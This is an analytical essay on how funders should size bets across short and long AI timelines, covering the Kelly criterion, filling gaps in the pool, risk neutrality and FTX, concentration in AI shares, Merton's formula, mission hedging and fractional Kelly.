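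Suppose a funder has $100 million to add to $900 million from others. The probabilities are still 40% for "soon" and 60% for "later", the impact weights are equal and the pool has log utility. The best split of the full $1 billion is $400 million for "soon" and $600 million for "later". The funder should bring the pool as close to that as it can (amounts in millions of dollars, "soon" first):

| Other funders | Best use of the new $100 million | Resulting pool |
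| --- | --- | --- |
| 450/450 | 0/100 | 450/550 |
| 390/510 | 10/90 | 400/600 |
| 300/600 | 100/0 | 400/600 |

When other funders have spent $450 million on each timeline, "soon" already has more than its share, and "later" remains below its share even if the funder gives it the whole gift. The last dollar of that gift still does 23% more good on "later" than it would on "soon". If the funder instead split the gift 40/60, the pool would be 490/510. That pool would need about $11 million more, divided in the same proportions, to do as much good as the 450/550 pool, so copying the ideal ratio wastes about 11% of the gift.

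A small funder's own grants can thus be extremely lopsided and still make the pool more balanced. Christiano similarly thought that supporters of a popular cause did not need to diversify their own investments and should use them to move the total towards the allocation the Kelly criterion recommends.

A smaller funder's best allocation changes more with its probabilities. Suppose other funders have spent $390 million on "soon" and $510 million on long timelines. A funder with $100 million should give "soon" nothing if its probability is 39%, and its whole budget if it is 49%. Each percentage point moves 1% of the total pool, which is 10% of this funder's budget. A funder with only $1 million would go from giving "soon" nothing to giving it everything within about a tenth of a percentage point, so in practice it should nearly always choose one side.

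The philosopher Toby Ord's impression, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, is that governments, academics and civil society do too little to hedge against an early arrival, but that people who already work on AI risk are hedging strongly and may even be betting on it. He suspects that people in the latter group underrate work that takes five or more years to produce results. If he is right, a small funder that wants to fill this gap could reasonably spend its whole budget on slow work, even if it thinks an early arrival quite likely.

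Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. A book that needs five years to have an effect therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would have without that risk. Like Cotton-Barratt, he expects the field to become less neglected over time, which favours direct work now. He isn't sure how the field divides its effort, because the full portfolio is hard to see.

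Several funders may also fill the same gap at once. Suppose five funders with $100 million each see a pool with $450 million for "soon" and $450 million for "later", and each assumes the others won't react. Each gives everything to "later", which raises it to $950 million. The best split of the $1.4 billion total is $560 million for "soon" and $840 million for "later", so together they should have given $110 million to "soon". Christiano warned that concentrated investments become less attractive when many supporters of the same cause make them. Funders can avoid overfilling the gap by sharing their plans before they commit the money.

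### How easily a risk-neutral allocation flips

The gap calculation assumes diminishing returns to the pool. A funder who is risk-neutral about the whole pool ignores what others have given and puts everything on the scenario with the highest product of probability and impact weight. If "soon" has a probability of 40% and "later" 60%, the choice flips when the impact weight of "soon" is 1.5 times that of "later". Raising that ratio from 1.4 to 1.6 raises the product for "soon" from 0.56 to 0.64, compared with 0.60 for "later", and moves the whole budget from "later" to "soon".

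With diminishing returns, the same change in impact weight has less effect. These are the best shares for "soon" when one funder provides the whole pool:

| Curvature η | Impact weight 1.4 | Impact weight 1.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (linear) | 0% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 66% |
| 0.375 | 45% | 54% |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 48% | 52% |

Nobody can estimate impact weights precisely enough to tell 1.4 from 1.6. The researchers Cotton-Barratt asked in 2015 differed by a factor of about 20 on just one of the quantities involved, the ratio of total resources for the two problems.

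If returns are linear, a funder who puts the weight on the wrong side of 1.5 loses little, because the two scenarios are then almost equally good. A funder who believes the weight is 1.6 when it is 1.4 gets 0.56 per dollar on average instead of 0.60, a loss of 7%. The loss is much larger if returns are logarithmic. The best split at a weight of 1.4 is then 48/52, and a funder who puts 99% of the pool on "soon" wastes the equivalent of 82% of it. Even with good probability estimates, a funder therefore needs to be confident that returns hardly diminish before concentrating the whole pool.

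Frequent reversals also cause practical problems. Tomasik notes that small organisations need stable funding and take a long time to grow. A research group can't dismiss its staff when an estimate falls from 1.6 to 1.4 and hire them back when the estimate rises again.

### When staking everything is right

*Extreme risk neutrality isn’t always wrong* describes a village where all 1,024 people have a fatal parasite. An altruist has one gold coin, which pays to cure one resident, chosen at random. The pharmacist offers a double-or-nothing bet with a 51% chance of winning, as many times as the altruist likes. Ten wins in a row turn the coin into 1,024 coins, enough to cure everyone.

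The chance of winning all ten bets is 0.51^10, or about 1 in 840. Each resident therefore has a 1 in 840 chance of survival if the altruist keeps betting everything, and a 1 in 1,024 chance if the altruist buys one cure. Betting everything raises each resident's chance of survival by 22%, but nobody survives 839 times out of 840.

At these odds, the Kelly stake is 2% of the bankroll. Even if the altruist could bet fractions of a coin, it would typically take about 35,000 bets to grow the bankroll to 1,024 coins.

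A commenter on the essay pointed out that staking everything is the best strategy only if the pharmacist stops after ten rounds. With no limit, the altruist can bet one coin at a time until the money runs out or reaches 1,024 coins. The chance of curing everyone is then about 3.9%, more than 30 times as high as when staking everything each round. Bold bets are therefore best when few rounds are left, and a funder may have very few chances to bet before AI arrives.

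The village also has linear returns, since each coin cures one more person until everyone is well. The author thinks AI safety is different, because the second $100 million of research "buys much less than the first". Even so, the author would have all but the very largest donors and organisations stake everything on a double-or-nothing bet with a 51% chance of winning, provided that it doesn't badly harm other people. Log utility for the pool gives a similar answer, because the Kelly stake on a $1 billion pool is $20 million. Any donor with less than that should stake everything, as long as the other donors' money doesn't depend on the same bet.

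### Ruin

Someone who keeps staking everything will eventually go broke, like Kelly's gambler with the unreliable wire. With a 51% chance of winning each double-or-nothing bet, the expected bankroll after 100 bets is about seven times the starting amount, but the chance of having any money left is less than 1 in 10^29. Constantin considers it absurd to choose a strategy for an outcome that will practically never occur. By this argument, long-run growth is reason enough to follow the Kelly criterion, whatever the donor's utility function.

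Bankman-Fried accepted the risk of ruin even when the stake was the whole world. The economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether he would play, and keep playing, a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of losing everything. He said he would, with some caveats about the details. When Cowen suggested that this would end in nonexistence, Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence."

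*Kelly *is* (just) about logarithmic utility* defends expected value more carefully, arguing that maximising it is still right when bets repeat. If repeated all-in bets seem wrong, the mistake is assuming that value rises in proportion to money, and that assumption is then wrong for a single bet too. Someone whose utility really is linear would be right to accept near-certain ruin for a small chance of a very large gain.

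The case for larger bets works well for small donors, because a donor's utility is nearly linear only while their money is a small share of the total. Suppose a donor has $1 million, other funders have $1 billion, and utility is logarithmic in the combined pool. If the donor can make repeated even-money bets with a 51% chance of winning, they should stake everything until five wins in a row have turned the $1 million into $32 million. The Kelly stake for the pool is then about $21 million, so the donor should start holding some money back. The donor has a 97% chance of losing everything before then, but that loss would cost the pool only 0.1% of its money.

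The small-donor argument gives no reason to play Cowen's game, because there is no other Earth to fall back on if the bet loses. Bankman-Fried's answer depends on moral risk-neutrality, the view that a second Earth is worth as much as the first. It also depends on one person being willing to take that risk for everyone else.

Separate bets can also reduce risk when different funders make them at the same time. Suppose 100 funders with $10 million each bet everything at even money, with independent 60% chances of winning. Together they would end up with $1.2 billion on average, and the chance that they lose money overall would be less than 2%. If one funder with $1 billion made the same bet, there would be a 40% chance of losing everything.

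Stefánsson argues in *Longtermism and social risk-taking* that a planner who considers a policy together with society's other risks should sometimes accept one that looks too risky on its own. Timeline grants lack the benefit of independent bets because they all depend on the same arrival date, but a funder can still reduce altruistic funders' combined risk by backing the scenario that others have neglected.

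### FTX

FTX collapsed in November 2022. Later that month, Haghani and White (2022) suggested in *A Missing Piece of the SBF Puzzle* that Bankman-Fried's near-zero aversion to risk might explain his story better than anything else. They had never met anyone else who made important financial decisions that way. Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm Alameda Research, later testified that he called himself "truly risk neutral", according to Coinage's *Inside the Courtroom Where SBF Was Sentenced to 25 Years*.

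Alameda bought billions of dollars of crypto investments that lost much of their value in 2022, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Fallen crypto mogul Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years in prison* (2024). How much to buy was a bet-sizing decision, and a firm that loses only its own money can go bankrupt without committing a crime. Bankman-Fried tried to cover the losses with FTX customers' money, and he falsified records to hide transactions, according to the appeals court that upheld his fraud conviction in June 2026. Customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion, as Neumeister (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*. The small-donor argument is about how much of their own money donors should risk, so it can't justify taking other people's money.

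Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk may still have contributed to the fraud. The sentencing judge, Lewis Kaplan, said that Bankman-Fried had been "betting on expected value" when he weighed the risk of getting caught against the chance of large gains (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). *Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong* gives a probability of about 80% that FTX would not have crashed without this attitude. One commenter disagreed and blamed arrogance and negligence, with the attitude to risk as a contributing factor at most.

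## The case for caution when funders hold the same AI shares

The small-donor argument works for a bet on a coin flip, because the flip doesn't affect anyone else's money. It is weaker for shares because, as Christiano noted in 2013, donors' investments tend to rise and fall together. In 2023 the economist Philip Trammell used this point as the basis for a general case against bold investing by philanthropists. His case is especially strong for AI safety, because so much of the field's money is in shares of a few AI companies.

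### A thousand managers

Trammell imagines a billionaire who should hold 60% shares and 40% bonds, and who divides the $1 billion among 1,000 managers. If 999 of them hold 60% shares, the last one should do the same. That manager shouldn't buy only shares just because $1 million is a tiny part of the fortune. The extra shares would pay off in years when the other 999 portfolios had also done well and the billionaire least needed the money.

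Donors to one cause are in the same position as these managers if their investments rise and fall together. Suppose AI shares will either gain 55% or lose 25% over the next year, with equal chances, while cash earns nothing. The average return is 15%, and the volatility (the standard deviation of yearly returns) is 40%. One donor has $10 million to invest, and others have $990 million for the same cause. The table shows how much more good the first donor can expect to do by holding shares instead of cash.

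| Curvature η | If the others hold cash | If the others hold AI shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (linear) | +15% | +15% |
| 0.375 | +15% | +10% |
| 1 (logarithmic) | +15% | +1% |
| 2 | +15% | −10% |

If the other funders hold cash, the donor gets the full benefit of the higher return at any curvature. If they hold AI shares, their pool of money is twice as large after a good year as after a bad one, so the donor's gains arrive when a dollar does the least good. With log utility, the advantage of shares almost disappears, and at a curvature of 2 the donor should hold cash.

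Trammell advises small donors to decide how risky the pool's investments should be, find out how risky they are now, and invest to move the pool toward the right level. Donors use the same reasoning when they fill a gap in the pool's grants. This reasoning can justify risky investing if other donors are too cautious, but a donor's small size alone does not.

### Company risk and market-wide risk

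A start-up can fail because its product is bad or because the whole market crashes. Risk specific to one company is called idiosyncratic, and risk common to all companies is called systematic. A pool of donors can spread idiosyncratic risk by owning different companies, but they can't spread systematic risk this way. If 100 equally rich donors each own a different start-up, with 80% volatility specific to the company and 40% from the market, the company-specific volatility averages out to 8% for the pool, while the market volatility stays at 40%.

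Trammell therefore accepts part of Shulman's advice about start-ups. Founders usually can't sell most of their shares, because buyers suspect that a founder who sells knows something bad or will stop working hard. Most people want a high expected return to make up for the risk of having so much of their wealth in one company. A small donor doesn't mind that risk much and can earn the extra return.

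But start-ups also tend to rise and fall more sharply than the market. Donors who founded start-ups therefore add a lot of market-wide risk to the pool, so Trammell thinks donors without start-ups should invest especially cautiously to offset it. The earlier advice to altruists left out this second step.

Company-specific risk also matters if a cause depends on only a few companies. With two equal holdings instead of 100, this risk still adds 57% volatility to the pool. Trammell advises the other donors to hold assets that tend to rise when those companies' industries fall. In 2022, FTX failed, cryptocurrencies crashed, and Meta and Asana, the two companies Moskovitz co-founded, lost most of their value. An endowment in safe bonds would have kept its value and could have done much more good afterwards, when money was scarce.

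### The reply about time horizons

A staff member at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) replied that much of the other money for a cause doesn't follow the stock market from year to year. For example, the rural poor depend on their governments, foreign aid and what they grow themselves. Subsistence farming provides about half of the calories in rural Africa, and a bad year in the stock market has little effect on how much those farms produce.

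The staff member agreed that the incomes of the poor and the value of philanthropists' investments probably rise and fall together over several decades. But even a permanent endowment will spend most of its present money sooner than that. If it earns 7% a year and spends 7%, it will have spent about three quarters of its original assets after 20 years, while growth on the remaining quarter keeps the total constant. By this reasoning, only about a quarter of the money should follow Trammell's cautious advice. The staff member also distrusted all such models as a guide to how much risk to take, and shared Trammell's general conservatism about investing.

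Trammell agreed that the long-run link might be weak enough to justify bolder investing. But he still thought it mattered that effective altruist donors seemed to have unusually volatile wealth.

The reply is much less convincing for AI safety than for global poverty. AI safety researchers have no equivalent of a harvest to fall back on, and much of the money they expect from other donors rises and falls daily with AI share prices. If timelines are short, a three-year fall in those prices could take up most of the time left before advanced AI arrives.

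### How much of the money is in AI companies

In July 2026, Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, estimated the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of donors connected with Anthropic at perhaps $400 billion. He warned in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* that this figure depends on "two specific and potentially volatile companies". He expected about half to come from the OpenAI Foundation. The total covers every cause, from medicine to animal welfare, so AI safety will get only part of it.

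Anthropic's listing in November made some of this wealth easier to measure. According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), the company's charitable fund, its employees' pledged shares and its matching gifts were together worth about $156 billion at $95 a share. Two trading days later, at $87.64, they were worth $144 billion. Each $1 change in the share price changes the total by about $1.6 billion. The total excludes the founders' pledges, worth $112 billion at the listing price, which are revocable and not legally binding.

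Few of these donors can diversify yet. Most shareholders must wait up to 180 days after the listing to sell, and the founders up to a year, though some of their shares may become available earlier. Coefficient Giving's main donors, Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, were early investors in Anthropic. The Associated Press reports that they moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. The charitable money still depends on Anthropic's success.

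Some of the concentration is voluntary. Lewars (2026), who advises large donors, reports in *Most donors get risk wrong* that Anthropic's staff had a chance to sell shares in April 2026, but so many kept theirs that buyers could not get as many as they wanted. He concedes that the staff's bet has paid off well so far, but still urges them to diversify. He cites Hendrik Bessembinder's study of about 26,000 American shares since 1926, which found that most returned less over their lifetimes than short-term government debt, and that 4% of the companies produced the whole market's net gain. Anthropic may well be in that 4%, but many of the donors exposed to its risk support the same cause, so a fall in its value would reduce that cause's funding from all of them at once.

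Lewars argues that if AI shares crash, most funding for effective altruism will fall at once, just when a dollar is worth most, and only donors who diversified will have money to give. Halving the funding pool doubles the value of the next dollar under log utility, but raises it by only 30% if the utility function has a curvature of 0.375.

### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

The Nasdaq index reached a record on October 6, 2026. By November 20 it had fallen 17.9%, and the chipmaker Nvidia had fallen 47.5% (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). One of the worst days was November 5, after the Democrats won the midterm elections. Investors feared that opposition to data centres would slow construction (Reuters, 2026, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*). An index of chip companies fell as much as 11.2% that day. CoreWeave and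 Nebius, which rent computing power to AI developers, had by then lost at least half their value in a month.

Anthropic went public during this period. By November 23 its shares were 21% below the price of their first trade but 5.6% above the offering price. That day the Nasdaq rose about 6% while Anthropic fell 1.4%, so risks specific to the company can matter even when the market recovers.

These events support Trammell's warning that donors' fortunes can fall together, but they don't show how many AI shares a donor should own, because that depends on future returns. A pool that had held no AI shares for the previous few years would have avoided the crash but missed the much larger rise before it.

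### Merton's formula

Unlike grants, AI shares suit the Kelly criterion, because they have a price and the funder can reinvest the gains. They are also a rough bet on short timelines. Technology shares fell in September 2026 after AI executives called for slower development (CBS News, *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*, 2026), although the Nasdaq lost less than 1% that day. A larger fall in November reflected fears about data-centre construction. According to Reuters, the bank UBS estimated that pauses could put at risk about 30% of the data-centre capacity America is expected to add in 2028. But interest rates and doubts about profits also move share prices, and a company can do badly even if AI arrives early.

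In 1969 the economist Robert Merton worked out how much an investor should put into a risky asset when the alternative is a safe one:

stake = excess return / (η × variance)

The excess return, m, is the average yearly return above that of the safe asset, and the variance, σ², is the square of the volatility. Investing a stake f adds fm to the average return, but the fluctuations reduce the value of that return to the funder by ηf²σ²/2. The gain grows in proportion to the stake and the reduction grows with its square, so the difference is greatest at f = m/(ησ²). This is the Kelly stake when η = 1.

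With a 15% excess return and 40% volatility, the Kelly stake is 0.15/0.16, or 94% of the bankroll. Halving the expected return halves the stake. These are the best stakes at 40% volatility; any above 100% means borrowing to invest:

| Excess return | η = 0.375 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7.5% | 125% | 47% | 23% |
| 15% | 250% | 94% | 47% |
| 30% | 500% | 188% | 94% |

Nobody knows which row is right, and at this volatility a funder would need more than a century of returns to tell a 15% average from a 7.5% one with much confidence. If a funder expects 15% and holds the Kelly stake of 94%, but the true figure is 7.5%, the stake is twice what it should be. The bankroll then grows no faster in the long run than it would have in the safe asset, despite the extra risk. This is a strong reason to shrink the estimated return before using the formula.

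Merton's model also assumes that prices move smoothly, but Trammell points out that sudden collapses are much more common than sudden jumps of the same size. At 40% volatility, a typical move over the six weeks of the autumn sell-off would be about 14%, but Nvidia fell more than three times that. A single company is more volatile than a basket of AI shares, and the worst weeks are easy to pick in hindsight, but a funder who relied on the model would have been badly unprepared.

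Trammell also objects that the formula counts only the amount of money and leaves out the harm done by cutting grantees' budgets. A funder whose grantees depend on steady support would therefore take too much risk by following it.

Future donations also affect the size of the stake. Some people compare a philanthropic community to a young worker, who has little in the bank but many years of wages ahead. Because wages are fairly safe, the young worker can invest boldly, even with borrowed money. Trammell thinks future donations are much riskier than wages, since causes go out of fashion and many new donors are founders of technology companies.

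His objection has a large effect in AI safety. Suppose today's funders have $10 billion and expect another $30 billion from people whose wealth is in AI shares, for a total pool of $40 billion. At a curvature of 2 and a 15% excess return, the pool should hold about $19 billion in AI shares. The future donors already hold more than that, so today's funders should hold none. With log utility, the pool should hold $37.5 billion, so today's funders should put $7.5 billion of their $10 billion into AI shares.

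Trammell guessed, with wide uncertainty, that philanthropists should take about as much risk as large American foundations, which typically hold around 70% shares, 10% cash and bonds, and 20% other investments. He made an exception for people with good reason to think the market has mispriced something, and thought effective altruists might understand the potential of AI better than most investors.

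### The dispute over tenfold returns

Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson, researchers at Forethought, think the market has badly underpriced AI. In Forethought's podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, they argue that a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously should expect investments to grow perhaps 10- to 100-fold. They favour spending most philanthropic money during an "intelligence explosion", when AI systems rapidly take over research and other skilled work. Charities struggle to find good staff today, but they could buy AI labour then.

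MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might give away 5% of its current budget before the end of 2029, according to Manifund, a grantmaking platform that had seen the draft. Manifund's August 2026 reply, *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, recommends 30–50% instead. Manifund distributes other people's donations, so it would benefit if donors gave sooner.

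The two sides disagree about both when to spend and how much to bet on AI shares, because tenfold growth is plausible only if the money is invested in AI. A donor who follows MacAskill's figure therefore keeps up to 95% of the budget in AI companies until 2030, and one who follows Manifund's keeps 50–70% there.

Kelly's formula gives a stake to compare with these. Let p be the probability that AI comes soon, G the profit per dollar of AI shares in that case, and L the fraction that the shares lose otherwise. With log utility the best stake is

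f = p/L − (1 − p)/G

which is Kelly's rule for a single bet, extended to bets that lose only part of the money. The probabilities in the table are illustrative, and the stakes are for the whole pool:

| Chance of "soon" | Loss if AI comes later | Stake if shares rise 10-fold | Stake if shares rise 100-fold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 50% | 73% | 79% |
| 40% | 80% | 43% | 49% |
| 20% | 50% | 31% | 39% |
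| 20% | 80% | 16% | 24% |

Whether the shares would rise 10-fold or 100-fold makes little difference to the right stake. The chance of a big rise and the size of the loss without one matter much more. With a 40% chance of a tenfold rise, a 95% stake is right only if AI shares would lose no more than about 39% in the scenario where AI comes later. Nvidia lost more than that in the autumn of 2026 alone. Manifund's 50–70% would be right if the loss were between about 52% and 71%. A donor with lower curvature should stake more, and one who expects AI shares to do well even if AI comes later could reasonably stake everything.

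Manifund's main argument is that other donors who expect transformative AI soon mostly own AI shares already, so their money will grow as fast as anyone else's. In its example, a donor can give $1 billion this year and provide half of all philanthropic funding. If the donor waits for a tenfold return, the $100 billion a year that other people are about to start giving will also have grown tenfold, so the donor's $10 billion will be about 1% of the total.

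In the example, the tenfold return does not make waiting more valuable, because the example assumes that impact is proportional to the donor's share of the funding. That assumption is correct at the margin if utility is logarithmic. The later pool is 505 times as large as the present one and the donor has ten times as much money, so a dollar saved does 2% as much good as a dollar given now. The return matters more if the utility function has lower curvature. Saving and giving are equally good at a curvature of 0.37, and saving is better below that. If all the shares rise 100-fold instead of tenfold, the break-even curvature is 0.54.

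However, much of that $100 billion a year will go to other causes. Berger, quoted in Asterisk, says the new AI wealth might produce about $40 billion a year for all causes, with a very wide range. If only a tenth of Manifund's $100 billion goes to the donor's own cause, the break-even curvature for a tenfold rise is 0.57. With log utility, a dollar saved still does only 18% as much good, so Manifund's conclusion holds unless returns to spending diminish slowly.

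The other disagreements are about what money will be able to buy. MacAskill thinks good opportunities today could absorb perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Manifund thinks there is room for far more, and points to the $20 billion it expects campaigns to spend on the 2026 American elections. It also argues that organisations need time to grow and that donors learn from giving, so grants made now improve later ones. MacAskill shares some of this concern, and worries that philanthropy may depend on slow real-world lessons that AI labour can't speed up.

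The writer Zvi Mowshowitz went further than Manifund. A comment on *Contra MacAskill* quotes him calling MacAskill's position "bonkers". He argues that by the time the saved money is available, either humanity will have lost or funding will be abundant. If he is right, saved money has a very low impact weight however much it grows.

Forethought's episode itself discusses several of these objections, including the danger that new money will crowd out old. It treats the case for waiting as much weaker for small donors, because they can usually put all their money into today's best grants, while a very large donor runs out of them. This reverses the usual advice that small donors should invest more boldly.

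Manifund's objection to waiting also applies to holding AI shares, but a donor can sell the shares without giving the money away immediately. A donor who thinks grants will be better in 2030 can save in bonds until then. This gives up the chance of a tenfold return, but if AI shares collapse, the donor will have money that other AI safety donors won't. Because so much of the pool is already in AI shares, donors who are free to sell have good reason to do so unless they are confident both that returns will be very high and that curvature is low.

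### Mission hedging

Donors may have reason to hold AI shares even when the shares are a mediocre investment, because they may need more money if AI progress is fast, and AI shares are likely to be worth more in that case. Holding assets that pay off when the problem is worst is called mission hedging. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran developed the idea for foundations, which might invest in companies whose activities they oppose and spend the profits on counteracting those activities.

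The stake formula can include this need if a funder multiplies each scenario's probability by its impact weight, rescales the results to add up to one, and uses them in place of the probabilities. If AI shares rise tenfold when AI comes soon and lose half their value otherwise, a 40% chance that AI comes soon gives a stake of 73% with equal weights. If money does twice as much good when AI comes soon, the 40% becomes 57% and the stake rises to 110%, which means borrowing to invest. If money does twice as much good when AI comes later, the 40% becomes 25% and the stake falls to 42%.

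Mission hedging reverses the advice to be cautious only if an extra unit of funding does more good when AI shares are booming, holding other donors' wealth fixed. Trammell saw arguments on both sides, since fast progress might make safety work more urgent, but a boom might also mean that companies have AI well under control and the work matters less.

The hedge may also pay out too late. In Forethought's 2027 scenario, the safety field is short of time rather than money. Anthropic's founders may be unable to sell some of their shares until November 2027. Money that arrives so late would do little for research, although it might still buy useful AI labour if MacAskill is right about what AI labour can do.

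*A generalized strategy of mission hedging investing in evil* considers AI safety one of the two most promising uses of mission hedging. It warns that a donor needs a suitable asset and a lasting commitment to the cause, since one who later changes causes will be left with the wrong investments. In theory, mission hedging can never do worse than maximising returns, because a donor who considers both money and need can still choose the highest-return portfolio when that is best.

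The hedge can be expensive. If AI shares have the same average return as the whole market but twice the volatility, 30% instead of 15%, and the market's compound growth is 5% a year, the AI shares' is only 1.6%. *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress* models a donor who wants to sell an old investment and can buy either the portfolio with the best return for its risk or one that follows AI progress. Hedging looks better if AI shares are very volatile and follow progress closely, or if the alternative portfolio is expected to do poorly. The author finds that the most obvious changes to the model weaken the case for hedging, but sees some room for disagreement.

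The hedge could also fail when the donor needs it most, because a serious accident might both make AI look more dangerous and lower AI companies' share prices. Some donors object to owning the shares at all, since investment may help the companies build dangerous systems faster.

For a funder making grants for both short and long AI timelines, AI shares are a suitable hedge only for the money meant for short timelines. Suppose the funder has $100 million, gives $40 million to urgent work now and saves $60 million for work that will be needed if AI comes later. If it keeps the $60 million in AI shares and they lose half their value in that scenario, only $30 million will be left. The funder should hold that money in assets that keep their value when AI falls short of investors' expectations, or make the long-timeline grants now.

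## The case for shrinking bets when probabilities are doubtful

An investor who overestimates the return on AI shares can stake twice the right amount and gain nothing from the extra risk. Many gamblers guard against the same danger by staking half of what the Kelly criterion prescribes. For a funder splitting a grant budget, doubt about a probability does not by itself change the best split, even though the probabilities of AI timelines are much more doubtful than those of a horse race. The best split does change if the funder's estimates are predictably too extreme, or if the funder can learn more before committing the money.

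### Why bettors stake half

For the even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning, the Kelly stake is 20% of the bankroll. The table compares this with other stakes. The third column assumes the expected 60 wins in 100 bets, and the last gives the chance of finishing those bets with less than the starting amount.

| Stake | Growth per bet | $100 after 60 wins in 100 bets | Chance of being behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
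| 10% (half Kelly) | 1.5% | $450 | 6% |
| 20% (Kelly) | 2.0% | $749 | 18% |
| 30% | 1.5% | $437 | 30% |
| 40% (double Kelly) | −0.2% | $78 | 54% |

Half Kelly keeps about three quarters of the growth and cuts the chance of being behind by two thirds, while double Kelly brings growth down to roughly zero. A bettor who misjudges an edge by a factor of two therefore loses much more growth by staking double the right amount than by staking half of it. If the stake is instead off by ten percentage points, the loss is nearly the same in either direction, because growth peaks at the Kelly stake and falls about equally on both sides. Hakobyan and Lototsky write that betting too little slows growth, while betting too much can lead to ruin.

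Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, give the two usual reasons for fractional Kelly: many bettors find the swings of full Kelly too large, and many distrust their own probabilities. The first reason depends on the curvature of the bettor's utility rather than on doubt, since a bettor with a curvature of 2 would stake about half as much even if they fully trusted their probabilities.

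### What happens when bettors estimate the odds

Baker and McHale (2013), in *Optimal betting under parameter uncertainty*, concluded that bettors who have to estimate their chance of winning should stake less than the Kelly formula gives for that estimate. They found that the reduced stakes did better than full Kelly in simulations and on tennis betting data.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but a bettor's estimate is equally likely to be 50% or 70%, so it is right on average. At even odds, a full Kelly bettor stakes nothing half the time and 40% of their bankroll the other half, and slowly loses money. Halving every stake turns the 40% into 20%, which is the full Kelly stake for a 60% chance, and raises average growth from slightly below zero to about 1% per bet.

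Uhrín, Šourek and colleagues ran the largest test of these methods in *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* (2021). Using statistical models of 2,700 Korean horse races, 16,000 American basketball games and 32,000 football matches, they simulated betting with each strategy at the actual odds. They chose the Kelly fraction on one part of the data and tested it on the rest, in 1,000 runs with the games in random order. The table gives the median final bankroll as a multiple of the starting one.

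| Sport | Full Kelly | Fractional Kelly | Worst-case Kelly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horse racing | 4.1 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Basketball | Ruined in every run | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Football | Ruined in every run | 10 | 6.2 |

In horse racing, the model was slightly more accurate than the betting public, and full Kelly had the best median. In the other two sports, the model was less accurate than the bookmaker, and full Kelly lost more than 99.99% of the bankroll in every run. The worst-case version, which assumes that the probabilities are wrong in the most damaging way within set limits, was the safest strategy in all three sports, but its median was always lower than fractional Kelly's.

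Fractional Kelly made money even with a model worse than the bookmaker's. Hubáček and Šír (2020) explain in *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* that a bettor's errors need to differ from the market's but need not be smaller. Uhrín and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands tails 40% of the time. The bookmaker thinks 35% and the bettor 45%, so both are wrong by the same amount. After a 5% margin, the bookmaker's odds pay $2.71 per dollar on tails, so the bet earns about 9 cents per dollar on average, but the bettor expects 22. The Kelly stake for the bettor's estimate is 13% of the bankroll, while the right stake is 5%. A bettor who keeps staking 13% will eventually go broke, even though the bet is profitable on average.

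A bettor with a real edge may, however, gain more from skipping doubtful bets than from halving all of them. Metel (2017), in *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates*, simulated bets on 6,000 races at Tokyo Racecourse, divided at random into five sets. From a starting bankroll of 500, full Kelly ended with 1,038 on average and half Kelly with 743. The most successful strategy ended with 1,244. It chose its stakes so that a minimum level of expected growth would hold with 99% probability, given the uncertainty in the model. It bet on half as many races as full Kelly but staked about two thirds more on each. This is thin evidence, since it comes from five simulations at one track.

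The right reduction also depends on what the bettor wants to avoid. In every case Chu, Wu and Swartz studied in *Modified Kelly Criterion JSM Poster*, doubt about the probability reduced the stake, but the size of the reduction varied markedly with how they penalised errors.

### When Kelly is too cautious

Full Kelly can also be too timid. Hsieh, Barmish and Gubner (2017), in *Kelly Betting Can Be Too Conservative*, consider a bet that nearly always gains 100% of the stake but rarely loses 100 times the stake. However unlikely the loss, a Kelly bettor never stakes more than 1% of the bankroll, because a larger stake could wipe it out, and Kelly maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, which is negative infinity at zero. If the loss has a probability of one in a thousand, the average profit is about 90 cents per dollar staked, but the Kelly stake is only 0.9% of the bankroll. If returns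 follow a bell curve, which has no limit on losses, the Kelly stake is zero.

Hsieh and colleagues contrast this with a practitioner who looks at 50 past results. There is a 95% chance that none of them is the large loss, in which case the practitioner stakes everything. Hsieh and colleagues regard the larger bet as closer to common sense. The example is awkward for their case, because a practitioner who keeps making this bet will eventually lose far more than the whole bankroll.

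In any case, this kind of excess caution hardly affects grants, because a grant can lose only what it cost.

### Why doubt alone does not change a one-off split

Suppose the funder with $100 million cannot decide between two forecasts. One gives "soon" a 20% chance and the other gives it 60%, and the funder finds them equally credible. If it puts x million dollars on "soon", the expected value is 0.2U(x) + 0.8U(100 − x) under the first forecast and 0.6U(x) + 0.4U(100 − x) under the second. The average of the two is

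0.4U(x) + 0.6U(100 − x)

This equals the expected value for a funder who is sure the chance is 40%. The two values are equal for every x and every utility function, so the two funders should choose the same split. Expected utility is linear in probability, so only the average probability matters when the funder has to divide the money once and for all.

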